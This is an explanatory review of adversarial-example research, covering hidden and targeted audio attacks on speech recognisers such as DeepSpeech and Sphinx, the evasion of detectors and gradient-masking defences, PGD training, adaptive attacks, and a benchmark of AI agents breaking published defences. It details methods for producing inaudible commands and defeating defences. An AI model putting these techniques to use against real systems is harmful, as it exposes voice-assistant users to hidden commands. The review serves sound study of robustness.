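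Two tests support gradient masking as the explanation. FGSM examples made on plain FCN-8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than examples made with CRF-RNN's own gradient. When the attack aimed at the least likely class, for which the loss is large and the gradient strong, the two networks were about equally vulnerable. DeepLab, whose CRF was not part of its training, gave the same results. The CRF did improve accuracy on unaltered images, raising the three-scale DeepLab's mean IoU from 73.9% to 74.9%.

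## 2016–2018: attacks on speech recognition, from hidden commands to chosen transcripts

In the first attacks on speech recognition, researchers built new sounds that a phone would accept as commands but that people couldn't understand. In 2017 another group instead added small changes to real recordings, which garbled the transcript but didn't produce the phrase they wanted. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner used small changes to make the transcript a phrase they had chosen.

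### Commands that people hear as noise

An always-listening phone will take commands from anyone nearby, or from a video playing in the room. If an attacker plays an ordinary spoken command, the owner may hear and cancel it. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked in *Cocaine Noodles* whether an attacker could exploit the differences between how people and machines recognise speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) developed the 2015 method further and added a stronger one.

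The earlier method is a black-box attack. Speech recognition systems usually cut sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduce each frame to a few numbers describing its main frequencies. This step is called the mel-frequency cepstrum, or MFC. It throws away much of the detail that helps people understand speech, so an attacker can throw it away too:

1. Convert a spoken command into MFC numbers and then back into sound, adding noise on the way.
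2. Play the result to the recogniser. If it fails to recognise the command, adjust the conversion to keep more detail.
3. If it succeeds, listen to the sound. If a person can still understand it, adjust the conversion to keep less detail.

Carlini and colleagues tested three commands on an Android phone and an iPhone, both using Google's recogniser. They played the commands through loudspeakers about three metres away, with background noise 15 decibels quieter than the command. They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to transcribe the sounds, with a bonus for each correct answer. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription meant the same as the command.

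| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well for "OK Google" but failed for "Call 911", which people understood slightly better after the obfuscation, although the researchers had thought the obfuscated version unintelligible. They suggest that the workers, who were all American, may have been primed to recognise the familiar phrase. They also point out that attackers who already know the phrase are poor judges of whether a stranger could understand it, and recommend testing candidate commands on other people first.

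The stronger attack is white-box and targets CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that doesn't use a neural network. For each frame, Sphinx computes 13 MFC numbers along with their first and second rates of change, making 39 in total. A statistical model scores how well these numbers fit each part of each phoneme (a basic speech sound such as "k" or "oo"), and a second model finds the most likely sequence of phonemes and words.

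The attacker works backwards from the phrase, which gives a sequence of phonemes. The attack builds the sound one frame at a time. For each frame, it calculates the MFC values that would best fit the next part of the sequence, then uses gradient descent to search for audio samples that produce those values. Each frame has 410 samples, but 250 of them overlap the previous frame and are already fixed, so the search can choose only the other 160.

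Carlini and colleagues used as few frames per phoneme as possible to make the result hard for people to understand. A phoneme in normal speech may last a dozen frames, but Sphinx could often recognise one from just four frames. Its model is fairly insensitive to how long a phoneme lasts, whereas people depend on that duration.

Sphinx recognised over 90% of these phrases when given the audio file directly, but at first none that came through a loudspeaker. A loudspeaker can't reproduce very sharp spikes in a waveform, so the researchers penalised such spikes in their search. They also played and recorded the sound during the search, and corrected the target by the difference between the MFC numbers they wanted and those they got. Generating "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 playbacks, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a quiet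 room.

The white-box commands sound much like white noise, and hardly anyone understood them. The researchers judged that only one of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. In a second test, they placed a hidden command between two phrases spoken by a person, and only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe it.

The same study tried several defences. A filter that deleted a random 8% of the audio samples cut the share of black-box commands transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by only about one percentage point. A classifier trained to distinguish normal speech from black-box commands detected 99.8% of those commands, but only 69% of 51 white-box commands, which it had not been trained on. The attacker did not try to get around the defence in either test, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker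 might be able to.

### Why a hidden command is a different kind of attack

A hidden command is not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because it is not a slightly altered version of a natural input. Carlini and colleagues describe their task as finding any sound that the recogniser transcribes as the command but that people would not recognise as speech. They call this an evasion attack, a broader term that also covers attacks on spam filters. Their sounds would still fit Tekeste and colleagues' looser definition of an adversarial example.

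They list two differences from the image attacks of the time. Extracting features from speech is more complicated, and their sounds had to survive being played and recorded, whereas attacks on images changed the digital file. They knew of no physical object that fooled an image classifier, although Kurakin and colleagues fooled one with printed photographs that same year. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper makes a sharper distinction, noting that hidden commands require new audio and cannot be made by modifying existing audio. It compares hidden commands to meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence, such as the random noise that the maxout network of 2014 classified as digits.

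The difference also matters in practice, because a burst of noise may make people suspicious even if they can't understand it. *DolphinAttack* (2017) points out that hidden commands are still audible and conspicuous. Its own attack makes the command inaudible, but it also synthesises a new signal rather than changing the transcript of an existing recording.

### Houdini

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) altered existing recordings in *Houdini*. Word error rate, like mean IoU in segmentation, has no useful gradient, so attackers usually raise the training loss instead. A higher training loss doesn't guarantee more wrong words, so Cisse and colleagues designed a loss that approximates either word error rate or mean IoU.

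Let s(x, y) be the network's score for the correct transcript y, and s(x, y′) its score for some other transcript y′. The Houdini loss is

P(γ > s(x, y) − s(x, y′)) · E(y′, y)

where γ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and E(y′, y) is the error rate of y′ when y is correct. Suppose E is 75%. If the correct transcript scores 2 points higher than y′, the probability is 0.023 and the loss is about 0.017. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.375. If the correct transcript scores 2 points lower, the loss is 0.73, almost the full error rate. Unlike the error rate, the loss changes smoothly with the scores, so it has a gradient:

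(1/√(2π)) · exp(−m²/2) · E(y′, y) · (∇s(x, y′) − ∇s(x, y)), with m = s(x, y) − s(x, y′)

Following this gradient raises the score of y′ and lowers that of y. The probit loss, an earlier loss with a similar purpose, adds noise to the network's weights and averages the error over hundreds or thousands of noisy copies. Houdini needs only one copy because its randomness is in a single number, and an exact formula gives the average over that number.

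Cisse and colleagues attacked a network similar to DeepSpeech 2, a successor to the system that Carlini and Wagner later attacked. It had a word error rate of 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They altered 2,620 recordings under an L∞ limit, using "Forty Two" as the other transcript every time. These are the word error rates after the attack:

| ε | With CTC loss | With Houdini |
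|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

Houdini did far better at every ε, but the error rate E in its formula may not be the reason. For a given pair of transcripts, E only multiplies the whole gradient by a positive number. Under an L∞ limit, the paper's formula for the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as FGSM does, so this scaling doesn't change the attack. The advantage more likely comes from comparing two transcripts, which gives the attack one to move towards as well as one to move away from.

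The character error rates in the same experiment are hard to reconcile with these figures. At ε = 0.3, Houdini produced a word error rate of 96.1% but a character error rate of only 12%. A hundred characters of English contain about 18 words, so 12 wrong characters would normally affect at most 12 words, or about two thirds of them. An error in a space can affect two words, but such errors would have to be very common to explain the gap.

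Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test to find out whether people could hear the changes. Listeners heard the original and the altered recording in random order, then one of the two again, and said which it was. They were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cisse and colleagues conclude that the difference isn't statistically significant. But they tested 100 recordings on at least nine people each, and with 900 independent answers, 53.73% would be about 2.2 standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence that people could sometimes hear a difference. The altered recordings also seem to have been made with ε = 0.05, so the test doesn't show that changes at ε = 0.3 are inaudible.

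The network received a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, so the researchers had to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound. One reviewer of *Houdini* (2017) heard buzzing in the sample files and suspected that this conversion caused it, according to the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper.

On segmentation, the improvement was much smaller. Cisse and colleagues attacked a Cityscapes network and measured the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the network's mean IoU took a change of 0.0026 with Houdini and 0.0037 with the training loss. In targeted attacks run until they stopped improving, the training loss needed a marginally smaller change (0.0389) than Houdini (0.0392). The same reviewer thought Houdini was clearly better for speech but saw no great difference on the image tasks.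 The targeted attacks did work, and one made the network output a label map in the shape of a minion, a cartoon character.

Cisse and colleagues had little success with targeted attacks on speech recognition and concluded that these seemed much harder than targeted attacks on vision systems. In one example, the speaker says "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target is "a green thank saint frenzier", which sounds fairly similar. The network's transcript was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the transcript was wrong but not necessarily close to the target.

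Cisse and colleagues also played a few altered recordings to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose model they had no access to. One sentence begins "Her bearing was graceful and animated", and Google Voice transcribed the original recording almost correctly. For the altered version, it produced "Mary was grateful then admitted". This suggests that untargeted adversarial examples can transfer between speech recognition systems, even when played through a loudspeaker, but the researchers report only individual cases and no success rate.

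### How DeepSpeech turns sound into characters

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a system that Hannun, Case and colleagues developed at Baidu and described in *Deep Speech* (2014). Earlier recognisers, including Sphinx, combine separately designed parts, such as a dictionary of phonemes. DeepSpeech instead uses one network, trained to convert sound features into letters.

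Mozilla's version first converts every frame of sound into MFC numbers. Carlini and colleagues summarise this conversion as

C · log(B · |A·x|²)

where A, B and C are fixed matrices. A turns the samples into frequencies, B adds up the energy in neighbouring frequencies, and C combines the logarithms into a short list. Every one of these operations has a gradient, so a computer can work backwards through them to the original samples.

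In Hannun and colleagues' network, the first layer takes as input a frame and the five to nine frames on either side of it. The next two layers process each time step separately. The fourth is recurrent, meaning that it passes information between neighboring frames, in both directions, so the output for any frame can depend on the whole recording. After one more layer, a softmax gives each character a probability. The original network avoided LSTM units, which keep a memory and update it at every frame, because they were slow to compute, but Mozilla's version uses them.

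Mozilla's documentation, *DeepSpeech Model*, lists the letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank as possible outputs. The system needs the blank because speech has more frames than letters. It turns a sequence of frame outputs into text by merging adjacent repeated characters and then deleting the blanks. If we write the blank as "–", the sequence a a b – – b becomes "abb". Without a blank between the two b's, they would merge into one.

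A sequence of frame outputs that reduces to a phrase is called an alignment of the phrase. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters, one from each frame, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all its alignments. Take the phrase "a" over two frames. Suppose that "a" has a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and that the blank has the rest. There are three alignments:

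- a a, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- a –, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- – a, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The phrase "a" therefore has a probability of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of two blanks, which give an empty transcript. The CTC loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

A real recording has far too many alignments to list, so the computer moves through the frames in order and keeps one running total for each position in the phrase. Each total covers all the partial alignments that have reached that position. For a phrase of 40 characters in 250 frames, the computer calculates about 20,000 totals.

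Finding the most probable phrase is harder than computing the probability of a given one, so speech recognition systems use shortcuts. Greedy decoding picks the most probable character in each frame and reduces the result, which can miss the most probable phrase. For example, if "a" has a probability of 0.4 in each of two frames and the blank has 0.6, greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty phrase. That phrase has a probability of 0.36, while the three alignments of "a" add up to 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64.

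Beam search decoding avoids some of these mistakes by following many candidates at once and adding up the alignments that lead to the same phrase. Hannun and colleagues kept between 1,000 and 8,000 candidates. They also added a score from a language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is in ordinary English. With the language model, the system corrected "prime miniter nerenr modi" to "prime minister narendra modi".

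### Carlini and Wagner measure loudness

In 2018 Carlini and Wagner looked for the quietest perturbation that would make DeepSpeech output exactly the phrase they wanted. They measured loudness by the largest sample, on the logarithmic decibel scale:

dB(x) = max over i of 20·log₁₀|xᵢ|

The distortion is the difference between the perturbation's level and the recording's:

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

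This is the L∞ distance divided by the recording's highest peak, on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, no sample changes by more than a tenth of the peak, and every further 20 dB divides that limit by ten. A distortion of −31 dB is 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8% of peak amplitude. According to the abstract, the altered audio is over 99.9% similar to the original. This figure probably refers to power, which is proportional to the square of amplitude, since 0.028² is about 0.0008, or 0.08%.

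The measure compares only the two peaks, so it doesn't show when the noise occurs. The same faint hiss may go unnoticed under a loud word but be easy to hear in a pause. Carlini and Wagner accept that the measure may not be perfect but expect a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible.

### The first stage: CTC loss and a shrinking limit

The attack is a version of their image attack with CTC loss in place of the logit margin:

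minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·CTC(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here t is the target phrase and τ is the loudness limit. They start with a high τ, which makes the problem easy. Each time the optimiser finds a perturbation that works, they lower τ and continue from there, until it can no longer find one. They minimise the perturbation's squared length and lower the limit in stages because minimising the largest change directly tends to make the optimiser oscillate, as it had with images.

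At every step, the attack backpropagates the CTC loss through the network and the MFC conversion to the individual audio samples, so the optimiser can change all the samples together. The white-box attack on Sphinx had to finalise each frame before moving to the next, so it couldn't correct an early frame that caused problems later.

CTC loss reaches zero only when the target phrase has a probability of 1, but DeepSpeech outputs the phrase much earlier. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript is correct once the loss is below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is enough if every other phrase is even less likely. An attack that keeps lowering the loss beyond this point changes the recording more than necessary.

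They tested the attack on the first 100 test recordings in Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases as targets for each. They left out phrases that a recording couldn't produce, for instance because it had fewer frames than the phrase had characters. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. In one published sample, an altered recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" is transcribed as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

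Cisse and colleagues were wrong if they meant that targeted attacks on speech rarely work, but they may have been right that speech is harder to attack. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L∞ change of 0.6% of the brightness range for a random target. The speech attack's change of 2.8% of peak amplitude is nearly five times as large, although the comparison is rough because amplitude and brightness are different quantities.

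It is less clear how audible the changes are. Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They call the perturbation nearly inaudible, but on their web page for the attack they tell visitors that the difference is subtle and can be heard by listening closely. They ran no listening test. In 95% of cases the distortion was between −45 dB and −15 dB, and −15 dB is almost 18% of the peak.

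Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB to the perturbation, so a phrase 40 characters longer needed a perturbation about 1.6 times as large. Longer recordings were easier to attack, though the researchers didn't have enough data to confirm that the two effects cancel out. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, but running ten at once reduced the time to a few minutes each.

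### The second stage: a fixed alignment

CTC loss has the same weakness in attacks on speech recognition as cross-entropy has in attacks on segmentation. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX". Only the last character needs to change, but making the network more certain of the A also reduces the loss, so the attack uses part of the perturbation for that.

Carlini and Wagner wanted to use a margin loss, as they had for images, because it drops to zero as soon as the right character is ahead. But a margin loss needs to know which character should appear in each frame, and a phrase has a vast number of alignments. They got an alignment from the first stage:

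1. Find an adversarial example with CTC loss, as before.
2. Record the most probable character in every frame of this example. These characters form an alignment π of the target phrase.
3. Keep π fixed. Starting from the perturbation already found, minimise ‖δ‖₂² + Σᵢ cᵢ·Lᵢ(x + δ, πᵢ) under a loudness limit.

Lᵢ, the margin loss for frame i, is the probability of the most likely wrong character minus the probability of the target character πᵢ, or zero if πᵢ is already the most likely character. (The published formula reverses the two probabilities, but the paper's text describes this version.) If πᵢ is D and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to X and 0.3 to D in that frame, the loss is 0.2.

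Each frame has its own weight, cᵢ, because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight for the whole phrase would have to be high enough for the hardest character, so the attack would change the easier parts of the recording more than necessary.

The second stage lowered the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, or from 2.8% to 1.3% of peak amplitude. However, these quieter examples work reliably only against greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but didn't match it exactly. The two-frame example shows how this can happen. Greedy decoding depends only on the top character in each frame, and the margin loss is satisfied when the right character is barely ahead. Beam search adds up the probabilities of many alignments, and those of another phrase can have a higher total. The 7 dB improvement therefore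 comes partly from attacking an easier system.

### Dense text, music and silence

The same methods work on less ordinary targets:

| Attack | Distortion | Share of peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB on average | 2.8% |
| The same, second stage, greedy decoding only | −38 dB on average | 1.3% |
| Speech to 50 characters a second | −18 dB on average | 12.6% |
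| Classical music to a phrase | −20 dB on average | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, or 50 characters a second, while someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second. At the maximum rate, the phrase has only one possible alignment, with a new character in every frame and no blanks, so Carlini and Wagner could use the margin loss without a first stage. Five seconds of audio can produce 250 characters of text at this rate, but the perturbation is more than four times as large as for an ordinary phrase.

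The music attack used five-second clips of classical music without speech. In the published example, a few seconds of a Bach cello suite are transcribed as "speech can be embedded in music". These attacks needed 20,000 optimisation steps, compared with at most 5,000 for speech. The listener hears music with some added noise and has no reason to expect a command, which removes the main weakness of the 2016 hidden commands.

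Silencing speech was the easiest attack, because the attacker only needs every frame to output either a blank or a space. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack. The attacker can silence the sounds in a long recording that aren't needed and keep the rest as part of the target phrase. With a short recording, the attacker has to create sounds that weren't there.

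### Why one step is not enough

Carlini and Wagner also tried FGSM, which takes a single step meant to lower the CTC loss for the target phrase, but it didn't produce targeted examples. For one recording, they plotted the loss along the FGSM direction and along the line to an adversarial example found by their own attack. The loss fell faster at first in the FGSM direction, but soon levelled off, well before the transcript was right. Along the other line, it kept falling until the transcript matched the target phrase.

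They blame the MFC conversion and the many rounds of LSTM computation, both of which are strongly non-linear. For example, the MFC conversion takes a logarithm. If the energy in a frequency band rises from 1 to 2, its logarithm rises by 0.69, but a further rise from 2 to 3 adds only 0.41. A gradient measured at the start therefore overestimates the effect of a large step.

They present this as preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't hold for audio. It is a problem for that explanation, but the comparison with images is less clear-cut than it looks, because FGSM was also poor at reaching a chosen label in images. On ImageNet, it succeeded 2% of the time with random targets. Its successes in 2014 were untargeted, and Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM can produce untargeted errors in speech too, although optimisation did so with less distortion. One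 gradient step can apparently make a transcript wrong, but producing a particular sentence exactly takes many steps.

### Surviving noise and compression

The quietest adversarial examples are fragile. Adding a little random noise to every audio sample removes the target phrase from the transcript, even when the noise is too weak to affect the transcript of a normal recording. An attack that minimises its perturbation stops as soon as the target phrase is the most probable transcript, so a small disturbance can make another transcript more probable.

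The remedy is expectation over transformations, a method that Athalye and colleagues had introduced for images in 2017. Instead of lowering the loss for a single recording, the attack lowers its average over random disturbances r:

minimise the average over r of loss(x + δ + r, t)

The computer can average the gradient over several random samples at each step, as in Arnab and colleagues' attack on random blurring. Suppose an example has a margin of 0.1 over the nearest wrong transcript, and the noise raises or lowers this margin by 1 with equal chance. The example then fails half the time, and it would always work only if its margin were above 1. A larger margin usually requires a larger δ. To survive random noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner's perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times as large.

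MP3 compression, like JPEG compression of images, has no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a straight-through gradient, computed as if compression left the input unchanged, as Arnab and colleagues had done for JPEG. Individual steps are probably wrong, but the errors average out over many steps. The resulting examples survived MP3 compression but needed about 15 dB more distortion, which makes the perturbation more than five times as large.

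If these increases applied to the average perturbation of −31 dB, it would rise to −21 dB for noise and −16 dB for MP3, or about 9% and 16% of peak amplitude. Changes of that size are much easier to hear. Carlini and Wagner don't report how many recordings they used for these two tests or how often the attacks succeeded.

### What the attack could not do

The attack requires full access to DeepSpeech's weights and works only on audio files fed directly into the system. When Carlini and Wagner played their adversarial examples through a loudspeaker, the system no longer transcribed the target phrase, and they acknowledged that this limited the threat in the real world. They expected later work to overcome the problem, as had happened with images. The hidden commands of 2016 had survived playback, at least on the loudspeaker they were made for.

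They left three other questions open. They didn't know whether one perturbation, the speech version of a universal perturbation, could make any recording transcribe as a chosen phrase. They hadn't tested whether a targeted example made for DeepSpeech would produce the same phrase on another recogniser. As far as they knew, researchers had tested defences only on images. They argued that a defence that really makes neural networks more robust should also work on sound, so speech could serve as a second test.

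## 2017–2026: defending image classifiers and testing the defences

### Ten detectors

Because networks kept misclassifying adversarial examples, several groups tried to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers.

They tested each detector against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector tries to fool only the classifier, while one with full knowledge attacks both together. An attacker with partial knowledge may know how the defender trained the detector but have to practise on a copy trained on other images.

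Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had claimed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Jan Hendrik Metzen's group had attached a detection network to a classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and Papernot's attack. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the examples from their own attack and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

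To attack a classifier and a detector together, they joined the two into one network. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits zᵢ, and the detector has a single logit d that is positive when an image looks adversarial. The joint network keeps the N logits and adds one for the class "adversarial":

z_N+1 = (d + 1) · max zⱼ

If the highest ordinary logit is 5, a d of 0.4 makes the new logit 7 and the joint network outputs "adversarial", while a d of −0.4 makes it 3 and the network outputs the ordinary class. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack on the joint network therefore finds images that get the target label and pass the detector. One MNIST detector had caught 98% of the examples made without taking it into account. The joint attack evaded it every time, and the mean L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

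Another detector relied on Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel's finding that pixel patterns that hardly vary among ordinary digits are unusually strong in adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of MNIST images, where pixels are almost always exactly zero until an attack changes them slightly. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

The most effective detector ran the network many times with dropout, switching off different units each time, and rejected images whose predictions varied too much. The joint-network attack failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then summed the logit-margin loss over many fixed dropout patterns, so that the image had to fool all of them, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the altered images were about five times as far from the originals as usual, but people still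 couldn't see the change.

### Training against PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a statement of what a robust network should achieve. They looked for weights whose loss is low even under the worst perturbation allowed:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. The training loop alternates between them:

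1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within ε of the original.
2. From there, run the iterated gradient sign attack, which takes small steps and keeps every value within ε of the original. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of 2 brightness levels, with ε = 8.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack the new weights from scratch.

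Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if δ maximises the loss, because a slight shift in δ at a maximum has almost no effect on the loss. Neither condition holds exactly, since networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

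The defence also depends on PGD finding a perturbation close to the worst possible one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they couldn't rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

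One-step FGSM training can fail because FGSM produces a narrow range of examples, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to other changes within the same bound. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training with a large ε gave no robustness to PGD and reduced accuracy on ordinary images. One step may be enough when ε is small, because the loss is then nearly linear within the bound and FGSM and PGD produce similar examples.

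*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how abrupt the failure can be. On CIFAR-100, a one-step method with added noise reached 22.68% robust accuracy at the smallest of four bounds, close to the 23.78% from ten-step PGD training. At the largest bound, the one-step method fell to 0.00%, while PGD training still gave 4.13%.

These are the original results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, at ε = 8/255:

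| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, about eight points more than with PGD training. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network was 89.3% accurate under the hardest attack at ε = 0.3. But small MNIST networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, even though they were accurate with ordinary training.

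### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD training was one of nine defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined from that year's ICLR conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking that the researchers call obfuscated gradients, in which the design of the defence itself spoils the gradient. They describe three kinds:

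- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes an operation such as rounding or causes numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence changes the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, for example when a defence repeatedly "cleans" the image before classifying it.

Some test results should make a researcher suspect masking, because they wouldn't occur if the attack were working properly:

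- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on δ still fails on some images, although such an attacker could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within ε finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate.

PSPNet had already shown the first of these signs in Arnab and colleagues' segmentation tests.

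Athalye and colleagues attacked defences with shattered gradients using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence applies a function g to the image before the network f classifies it, and g has no useful gradient. The attacker computes f(g(x)) exactly in the forward pass. In the backward pass, from the loss to the pixels, the attacker replaces the gradient of g with that of a similar smooth function. If g returns something close to its input, as JPEG compression does, the substitute can be the identity function, which gives the straight-through gradient used in the segmentation and speech attacks. Using the substitute in both passes worked much less well or not at all, because the attacker was then attacking a different network.

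Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, was meant to break the linearity that causes adversarial examples according to the 2014 theory. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. The code doesn't change until the pixel crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0%.

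The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The combined network was vulnerable to BPDA because it had been trained against a weaker attack.

Against randomised defences, the attack uses expectation over transformations, which averages the gradient over many random choices. One such defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they thought that attacking over many more random choices was computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient reduced accuracy to 0%.

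Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that masked gradients and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences were PGD training and a variant of adversarial training with much lower claimed accuracy, and the attacks did not reduce the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. This is good evidence for PGD training, although at 47% accuracy it still misclassified more than half the attacked images.

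### Attacks designed for one defence

Meanwhile, defenders were starting to test their own work with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost none did so in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and, using only known techniques, found stronger attacks on every one. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

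One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero. It was designed to mask the gradient. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient is valid only over a minute distance. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 didn't reliably raise the loss. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

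Another defence added noise to each image and checked how far the logits moved. It caught standard attacks for two different reasons. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the class boundary, where a little noise can change the label back. The adaptive attack took an ordinary image of another class and altered the original until its logits matched:

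minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖₂²

Here x_t is the ordinary image. Its logits have normal confidence and normal resistance to noise, so an image with matching logits should pass the detector. With the objective averaged over random noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector never caught it.

Sometimes a very simple attack worked. One classifier built from generative models used so much randomness that it misclassified 5–10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image again until the classifier got it wrong.

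No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need tuning for each defence.

### How much can a standard test do?

Results from hand-made attacks are hard to compare, however, because a low score may reflect a weak defence or an attacker who put in more effort. AutoAttack, also from 2020, runs the same four attacks, including a black-box attack and modified versions of PGD, on every model. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack and reports that AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of almost all the defences in a large study. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

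The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and the MeanSparse entry shows why they are needed. MeanSparse adds an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal values. When applied to the best CIFAR-10 model, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But PGD with a BPDA substitute for the new operation lowered that figure to 73.10%, so RobustBench lists MeanSparse second.

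Language models might eventually automate the work that AutoAttack leaves to people. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without human help. Its agent broke 75% of the defences written as homework-style exercises, but only 13% of those in real research code. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%, so success on the exercises does not reliably predict success on real code. Automatically breaking a fifth of the real defences already weakens the claim that every adaptive attack needs an expert. These results date from March 2025, and newer models may well do better.

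### Randomized smoothing

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. RobustBench cautions against defences that use randomness, except those with provable guarantees, for which it cites Cohen and colleagues (2019). Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label.

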